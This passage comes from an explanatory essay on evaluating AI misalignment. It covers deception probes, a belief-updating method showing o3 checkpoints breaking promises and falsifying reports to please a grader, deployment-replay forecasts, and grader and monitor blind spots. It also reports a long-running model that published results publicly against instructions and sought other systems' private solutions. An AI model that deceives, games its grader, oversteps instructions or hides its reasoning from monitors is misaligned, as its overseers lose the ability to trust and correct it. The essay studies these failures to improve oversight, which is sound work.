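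Real tasks offer more evidence of this kind, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. Smith and colleagues are hopeful about such settings but warn that natural behaviour has many possible explanations and may be just habit. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools under pressure, labels deception from the agents' behaviour, so its labels don't establish motive. It reports that a probe for falsification scored 0.979, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But the probe detected only 57 percent of the falsified runs at a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, and 19 percent at a threshold that flagged 1 percent.

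The activations in that test came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of agents running on Gemini. The probe could therefore detect signs of falsification in the text, but it had no access to whatever led Gemini to falsify anything.

Finally, a detector built on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect detection in a bluffing game where the model made up its own lies, even when the experimenters told it to make them sound natural. But they had also told it to make the user believe something false, so all the lies were instructed. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares spontaneous and instructed lies by fitting probes on each kind and testing them on the other. It also reports that being able to detect deception doesn't always mean being able to control it, so the activations that reveal a lie may not be the ones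 that produce it. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can test whether a detector works on strategic deception without some examples of it, though they don't predict that detectors will fail to generalise.

One proposed test needs no labels for individual statements. Two evenly matched players play a game that rewards lying, and only one of them gets the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half of the games, the detector is useful. But it might still rely on a shortcut. In the party game Werewolf, for example, the werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector could succeed by recognising werewolves rather than lies.

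### Two copies and opposite documents

Smith and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to the relation between beliefs, desires and actions. An observer who knows two of these can reasonably guess the third. Biologists know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety, so they can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. A language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain. If experimenters could set the model's beliefs, they would have only its desires left to infer.

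Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, but they should behave differently once they believe that the grader and the developers disagree. The experiment creates that disagreement in four steps.

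1. Choose two interchangeable habits. One pair consists of ways to build a list in the programming language Python, with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension.
2. Generate about 4,600 invented documents for each authority, such as news articles, memos and style guides. One set describes a grader that gives higher marks for comprehensions, and the other describes company leaders who insist on loops.
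3. Finetune one copy of the model on both sets. Finetune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning these preferences, and count how often each uses a comprehension.

The documents never describe an AI model adopting either style, because the copies might then imitate it. The result is the gap

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

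Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often style $f$ appears in the copy trained to believe that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the developer $D$ prefers the alternative. The other term is the rate in the copy with the opposite beliefs. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it follows the developer's. Højmark and colleagues usually convert each rate to log-odds, $\ln\big(R/(1-R)\big)$, before subtracting, because a rate already close to 0 or 100 percent can't move much further.

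Højmark and colleagues included both authorities' preferences in the documents because a simpler version, in which each copy learned about only one authority's preference, had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents about a fictional European law in favour of comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply, so it used comprehensions. They call this belief transfer, and it makes a reward-seeker look the same as a helpful model that assumes users want whatever the grader rewards.

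Stating the preferences in the prompt would take much less effort, but a model can recognise such an obvious conflict as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried this on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, the gap did not grow during training, but it did when they used documents. The two methods disagree, which is a failure of convergent validity by Campbell and Fiske's standard.

Højmark and colleagues trust the documents over the other method. They point out that the later version reasoned more about being tested and was generally less responsive to instructions in the prompt, either of which could have distorted the other method's results. They also distrust those results because they contradicted the expectation that reward-seeking grows with training. This is a weaker reason, since the experiment was meant to test that expectation.

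### Checks on models with known targets

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three model organisms from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They compared each organism's target with the other authorities, including the fictional European law, in four sets of programming tasks. The gap favoured the trained target in 33 of 36 comparisons. For example, when the choice in short Python tasks was between comprehensions and loops, the organism trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points in favour of the grader over users.

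All three failures involved the organism trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute the failures to the organism, partly because it had learned its target less well than the others. The evidence that it learned less well is mixed. When asked whom it served, it named users 82 percent of the time, while the other two organisms named their own targets 99 and 94 percent of the time. But in a separate test of choices, it sided with users 72 percent of the time, while the others sided with their targets 67 and 70 percent of the time.

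Their other explanation is more convincing. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and training it to please users moved the gap towards users in all four sets of tasks. This suggests the method is better at detecting a change in motive than at identifying which authority a single model serves. As with other model organisms, the motives of these three may also be easier to detect than motives that arise in ordinary training.

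A further check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The table shows the average gap in favour of the grader over the other authorities, for comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks.

| Base model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had acquired a broader tendency to satisfy graders. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi. But the known label covers only the cheating, and a model can learn a particular trick without acquiring a general tendency to satisfy graders. Kimi's small gap may reflect a weaker motive, or it may arise because the documents described OpenAI's graders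 and leaders, while Kimi comes from another developer.

### Broken promises in o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of the reinforcement learning that gave o3 its abilities. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whichever authority the grader was paired with. Gaps between other authorities changed much less.

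A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a restricted file-editing tool to finish a task, but a supervisor granted access only if the model promised never to use it. One copy had learned, from documents, that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it, in about 300 attempts.

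| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when that meant going against the leadership. The pattern was similar in a task where the model had to falsify an official report to succeed. The gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

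After finetuning, the rate of broken promises stayed near its original level at the late checkpoint, and at the early checkpoint it fell well below that level under both sets of documents. This is puzzling because the belief that graders reward finishing at any cost might be expected to make broken promises more common. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty and promises make any model more honest, regardless of who the documents say values honesty.

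A little algebra shows why this need not spoil the comparison. Let $b$ be the original log-odds of a broken promise. Suppose that reading about honesty lowers the log-odds by $s$ in both copies, and that the belief about the grader raises them by $g$ in one copy and lowers them by $g$ in the other. For the late checkpoint,

$$b - s + g = \ln\frac{0.87}{0.13} = 1.90, \qquad b - s - g = \ln\frac{0.09}{0.91} = -2.31.$$

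Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $g = 2.1$, whatever the value of $s$. The same calculation for the early checkpoint gives $g = 0.37$. If the late checkpoint's original rate was also about 87 percent, then $s$ must be about 2.1 too. On this account, the first copy's rate stayed the same because two large effects cancelled out.

The calculation fails if $s$ differs between the copies. A story about a grader that rewards honesty might promote honesty more than a story about leaders who ask for it, for reasons unrelated to reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues argue that such differences between documents can't explain a change from one checkpoint to another, since both checkpoints learned from the same documents. The argument is reasonable but assumes that both checkpoints used the documents in the same way.

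On the coding-style tasks, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned the documents' claims more often. On ten of these tasks, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, about 1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers mentioned the claims, compared with about 11 percent of the late one's. The gap still grew between the two checkpoints when Højmark and colleagues kept only answers that correctly recalled a preference, but this left at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten tasks.

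### What sensitivity to a belief reveals

The method measures the part of a motive that predicts behaviour in other circumstances, which a record of good behaviour cannot show. It also avoids some of the labelling problems. One copy breaks its promise 87 percent of the time and the other 9 percent. Both face the same fictional supervisor and the same task, so neither role-play alone nor a simple reflex triggered by the task can explain the difference.

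But the experiment doesn't show that the model deceives strategically, like the poker player in Smith and colleagues' scheme. Strategic deception depends on what the deceiver believes about the person being deceived, but the experiment changed what the model believed about the grader. To test for strategic deception, researchers could train one copy of the model to believe that supervisors check every use of the tool and another to believe that they never do.

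The method also cannot show why a model seeks high marks from its grader. Suppose two flight assistants change their recommendations to suit the grader. One seeks high marks for their own sake, so its reward-seeking is terminal. The other's reward-seeking is instrumental, because its goal is to steer customers towards a particular airline later and high marks help it avoid retraining until then. Both would show the same gap. They would behave differently only when the grader no longer had power over them, which is also when the second assistant would become dangerous. In principle, researchers could distinguish them by comparing another pair of copies of each, one believing that low marks lead to retraining and the other believing that they don't.

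The gap also depends on which authorities are compared. A model that follows the grader over the leadership might follow something else over both, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, because a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

Every such inference assumes that the finetuning changed the intended beliefs and little else. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and finetuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts, so they cannot rule out other effects. They scanned about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected the implanted information was fake, and found one. This is encouraging, but the scan could detect only doubts that a model wrote down, and more capable models may notice the implanted beliefs without saying so.

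The model also has to draw on both beliefs when it acts. The o3 checkpoints usually remembered what each authority preferred when asked directly, but their written reasoning on four sets of coding tasks almost never mentioned any authority except the grader. If a copy recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks but forgets that the leadership likes double ones, it may assume that everyone prefers single ones. That would be the belief transfer that the opposing documents were supposed to prevent. The check on correctly recalled preferences doesn't rule it out, because an answer qualified if it recalled at least one authority's preference.

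This problem seems less likely to affect the promise experiment. In one published transcript, which Højmark and colleagues say they chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint noted that the leadership treats any lie as a failure, reasoned about how the grader would mark the task, and broke its promise.

A large gap is therefore more informative than a small one. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If a travel company tried it on a new assistant and found no gap, the assistant might be indifferent to its grader, or the documents might have failed to change its beliefs. Asking the assistant what its grader rewards would not show which explanation was right, because a model can repeat a claim without acting on it. Before concluding that the assistant was indifferent, the company would have to show that the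 same documents produce a gap in a version it had trained to please the grader.

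## Deployment records: forecasts checked against later behaviour

Experiments on motive matter because they should predict what a model will do in circumstances nobody has tested. Once a company releases its assistant, it can observe some of those circumstances and check its predictions, which is called predictive validation. For example, a travel company could settle on a measure, use it before release to forecast how often its assistant will hide a fee, then apply the same measure to real bookings and compare the two rates. The later record replaces the missing label, assuming the record is correct.

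### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reports such a check on ChatGPT. The researchers forecast the behaviour of a new model $X$ from conversations that users had with an earlier model $Y$. They pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have $X$ write the next answer. An AI grader then labels the answer. The share of these answers that show misbehaviour $c$, written $r_c(X \to Y)$, is the forecast of $r_c(X)$, the rate after $X$ is released. The method draws its situations from recent real use instead of having a test designer invent them, which matters for the gap $G$.

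The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding tools and conversations with attached files. The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were deception or evasion, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

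The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test, because the researchers froze them before looking at the outcomes and so couldn't have fitted them to the results. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

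### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. The other assumed that every rate would be the same as the previous model's.

| Comparison | Simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
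| Direction of large changes in disallowed content, three releases | 12 of 13 right | 7 of 13 right (challenging prompts) |
| Direction of all changes in disallowed content, three releases | 20 of 27 right | 16 of 27 right (challenging prompts) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, disallowed content | 6 of 9 categories | 3 of 9 (challenging prompts) |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, all categories | 11 of 20 categories | 9 of 20 (no change) |

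A large change is a change by a factor of at least 1.5. The first row makes the simulation look slightly better than it should. Three of the other method's six misses concerned extremism, where the challenging prompts had produced no failures in any model and so could not indicate a direction. The row also includes only changes that turned out to be large, which nobody could know in advance. A company would want to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. The simulation still did well on that measure. By the study's published rates, it forecast 12 large changes in disallowed content and got the direction of ten of them right.

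The main test asked whether the simulation's forecasts were better overall than assuming no change. If $p$ is the forecast rate and $q$ the rate observed later, the score for one category is

$$-\big[q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

and lower is better. On average the simulation scored slightly worse than the assumption of no change, with a p-value of 0.66. That means that if neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

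This scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, so a few categories decided the result. The most important was fabricated facts, where a model presents something as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. The simulation forecast 127 cases per 100,000 answers, the previous model's rate was 268, and the observed rate was 322. Without this category, the simulation would have had the better average. If we also leave out lying about tools, the simulation's best category, it has the worse average again.

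The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. GPT-5.2 did this in 11 of every 100,000 answers. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates across three releases. Some behaviours are always far more common than others, so forecasts can correlate highly with observed rates without predicting how those rates change. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that rates stay the same. The typical error is more informative, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor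 of 1.5.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The ratio of forecast to outcome then splits in two:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left-hand factor reflects changes in the conversations, and the right-hand factor reflects differences between the simulation and the real service. The largest errors came mainly from the right-hand factor. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. But nobody can measure the right-hand factor for a new model before its release. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured it on GPT-5.5 instead, which helps only if the simulation distorts both models' behaviour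 in similar ways.

The same system card shows how hard it is to keep a measure fixed. OpenAI could not fairly compare its forecasts of GPT-5.5's behaviour with the outcomes because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Changes that may improve later forecasts also make earlier ones harder to check.

The researchers also looked for kinds of misbehaviour they weren't already tracking. In a retrospective test, an automated audit of the replayed answers would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. The audit found no new kinds in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. If it notices everything that occurs at least ten times, any new kind probably affects no more than about three in 100,000 answers. The only evidence that the audit is this sensitive is its success in the retrospective test, where the behaviour was fairly common.

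### Whether models can recognise a replay

Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests, because real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking separate copies of it to classify conversations as tests or real use, and by having AI monitors search its reasoning for mentions of tests or oversight.

| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
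|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoned about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |
| Reasoned that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |

On all three measures, the replays resemble real use far more closely than they resemble conventional tests. In this comparison, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues its predecessor's conversations and might notice that the earlier answers are in a different style. Similar rates also don't prove that the model couldn't tell a real conversation from a replay if it saw the two side by side.

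For coding agents, the researchers compared real and simulated work side by side, using about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI's own employees. An unreleased agent can't safely repeat such work on live systems, so another AI model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated continuations of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. When the model simulating the tools could consult the original record, the code and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance. A more capable judge might still tell them apart. When OpenAI repeated the comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, the figure was 42 percent.

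### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't read ChatGPT's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 64 percent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

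Sheahan and Carroll examined five models this way in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026). About 95 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected to agentic work, such as misreporting what a tool did. Old chats contain little agentic work, so an outside evaluator could learn much less from them about how an assistant handles customers' bookings than about how it talks to customers.

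Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge how 15 models from four developers answered WildChat prompts. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, its ranking was almost identical to Petri's (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality, which would make the agreement weak evidence about serious misalignment. They also worry that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, based on o3, ranked the models in nearly the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a shared bias.

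### When one grader marks both the forecast and the outcome

In the main study, GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replayed answers and the real ones. Its errors can therefore cancel. Let $r$ be the true rate of a fault, $s$ the share of faulty answers that the grader flags, and $f$ the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

$$m = s\,r + f(1-r).$$

If the true rate in the simulation is $r'$ and the grader makes the same kinds of error there, the difference between forecast and outcome is

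$$m' - m = (s-f)(r'-r).$$

This is zero whenever $r' = r$, however bad the grader is.

Suppose a flight assistant hides a fee in 40 of every 100,000 answers, both in the simulation and in real use. The grader flags half of these answers and no good ones. It therefore finds 20 per 100,000 in the simulation, which becomes the forecast, and the same rate in the deployment records. The forecast matches the records exactly, but both are half the true rate.

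Shared errors can also hide that a model has become worse. Suppose the next version hides fees twice as often, in 80 of every 100,000 answers, but words those answers so cleverly that the grader catches only a quarter of them. The forecast and the measured outcome are both 20 again. The company would conclude that nothing had changed, although twice as many customers were paying hidden fees.

False alarms also matter when the fault is rare. The measured rate of extremist content for GPT-5.4 was 4.6 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flagged one good answer in 25,000 would account for about 4 of those 4.6.

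A successful forecast therefore validates the simulation more than the grader. It shows that replayed conversations produce about as many flags as real ones. The company needs labels from another source to learn whether the flags are right, as with any other use of AI judges.

Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards, but give no figures for their agreement with human labels. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, the grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, so more of its flags are wrong. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms in the same category. This category contributed most to the simulation's unfavourable result in the main test, so part of that result may be due to grader errors.

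OpenAI has published a comparison with human labels for a different grader, the monitor that reviews its internal coding agents. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means something a user would probably not expect and strongly object to. People had labelled 21 real transcripts as level 3, and the monitor rated them at least that high 97.6 percent of the time. On 63 borderline transcripts, it did so 69 percent of the time. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound, even a perfect result on 21 transcripts would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 87 percent. If people had found some of the transcripts because the monitor flagged them, 97.6 percent would also be too optimistic, since the sample would leave out transcripts the monitor had missed.

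OpenAI also tested how well the monitor detected unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, it removed the description from the monitor's instructions and ran the monitor again on examples of that kind. The monitor still rated 95 percent of level-3 cases 2 or higher, but rated fewer than half at level 3. At the time, human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably have missed many cases of a new kind.

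People could find what a grader misses by labelling random unflagged answers, but this would be slow. In the example with 20 missed fees per 100,000 answers, they would read about 5,000 answers to find one.

### A long-running model that passed its tests

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described failures that the company's tests had not predicted. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model published its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. OpenAI paused access to the model.

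The length of the jobs may be part of the explanation. If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of an unacceptable act at each step, a ten-step test will reveal at least one about 1 percent of the time, but a job of 1,000 steps will include at least one about 63 percent of the time. The model was also more persistent than its predecessors, which had usually stopped when they met an obstacle. And some of its actions looked acceptable one by one but together led to a result nobody would have approved, so a grader that judged each action separately could have passed all of them.

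OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. It then replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious breach of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

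Replaying known incidents shows whether the safeguards would have caught them. It doesn't give a detection rate for other failures, because those incidents guided the safeguards' design. The weeks of later use are better evidence, but only if the monitor would have detected a serious breach. OpenAI also reports that when a model did better on the tests derived from incidents, it behaved more safely in actual use. This is the kind of predictive validity the earlier tests lacked, although OpenAI gives no figures for it.

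Replaying conversations with an older model might not have predicted these failures either, because people gave the new model longer and harder jobs, and the old records contained few situations like the ones in which it failed. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that forecasts will stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do. OpenAI has since had some success forecasting the effects of a smaller change. Its simulation of internal coding work forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size.

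### The model and the system around it

A position paper from May 2026, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, offers a general reason for such surprises. It treats deployed behaviour as a function of three things,

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ is the software and instructions around it (its prompt, memory, tools and user interface), and $C$ is the context, including the users, their tasks and whoever supervises the system. Two travel companies could use the same model, with one letting it book at once and the other requiring it to confirm the dates and baggage first. Their customers would have different experiences, but a test of the model alone would give both companies the same score. Such a test can therefore identify $B$ only if $S$ and $C$ are fixed or make no difference.

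The paper supports this with two studies. In the first, two trained coders examined 16 benchmarks. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, and only one gave even partial credit for letting users steer how the model works. In the second, three models answered medical, legal and technical questions under four different system prompts, producing 180 transcripts. Coders who didn't know which prompt was in use scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check it. The table gives the average scores on the questions that left out important details, each based on 12 transcripts.

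| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for help with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

The prompt changed the models' ranking as well as their answers. Llama was best with the plain prompt and Claude with the other one, so a buyer who compared the models under one prompt could choose the wrong one for a product that used the other. The samples are small, though, and the change for Llama could be due to chance. The experiment also varied only the prompt, and measured help with checking rather than alignment in general.

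The argument shows that tests of a model don't determine how it will behave in use, but they might still predict it well. The simulation study provides some of the best evidence on how well they do. Its replays kept the users' real messages and changed only the model, and they usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. But the largest errors arose mainly because the simulated software differed from the real service. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at different rates in the two settings even when it answered the same kinds of conversation, as one would expect from the paper's argument.

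OpenAI's forecasts also leave out the deployed system's other safeguards. They estimate how often the model produces disallowed content before those safeguards intervene, so the GPT-5.5 system card says OpenAI expects the rate in actual use to be lower.

According to the paper, companies need benchmarks even though they already measure their products in use, because clicks, customer retention and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company, not necessarily whether it serves the user. A flight assistant that hides fees could do well on all three. Falling user sentiment reflects the user's interests more closely, but it too depends on customers noticing the problem.

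### Rare, delayed and concealed failures

Deployment records cover more situations than any test, but some failures are too rare to appear even there. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If risky conversations were 100 times as likely to enter the sample, each failure found among them would count as a hundredth of a failure. This helps only if somebody knows which conversations are risky. OpenAI accepts in a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

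Other failures appear too late for this method to detect. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's behaviour between seven and 21 days after its release, and the grader labelled one answer at a time. If an assistant books a connection that is too tight, the traveller leaves the conversation satisfied and misses the flight three months later. The simulation has a similar limit because it generates only one new answer per conversation. Preliminary experiments with more turns showed no meaningful improvement, but they could not reveal harm that occurs after the conversation ends.

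Concealed failures are the most serious problem for predictive validation, because they can be missing from both the forecast and the record. Several of OpenAI's graders rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that this model has more control over what appears in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions, even though it respects safety restrictions more often than its predecessor. A fall in the measured rate of deception could therefore mean that the model deceives less, hides deception better, or both.

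Companies can catch some concealed failures with records that don't depend on the assistant's words or the grader's judgement. The travel company could compare the price quoted in each conversation with the amount the customer eventually paid. A hidden fee would show up as a difference, even if the customer never complained and the grader missed it. The company could also compare each recommendation with the other fares on sale then, which would expose favouritism towards the sponsor. But an assistant that serves travellers only while somebody is comparing prices would pass these checks for as long as the company kept running them.
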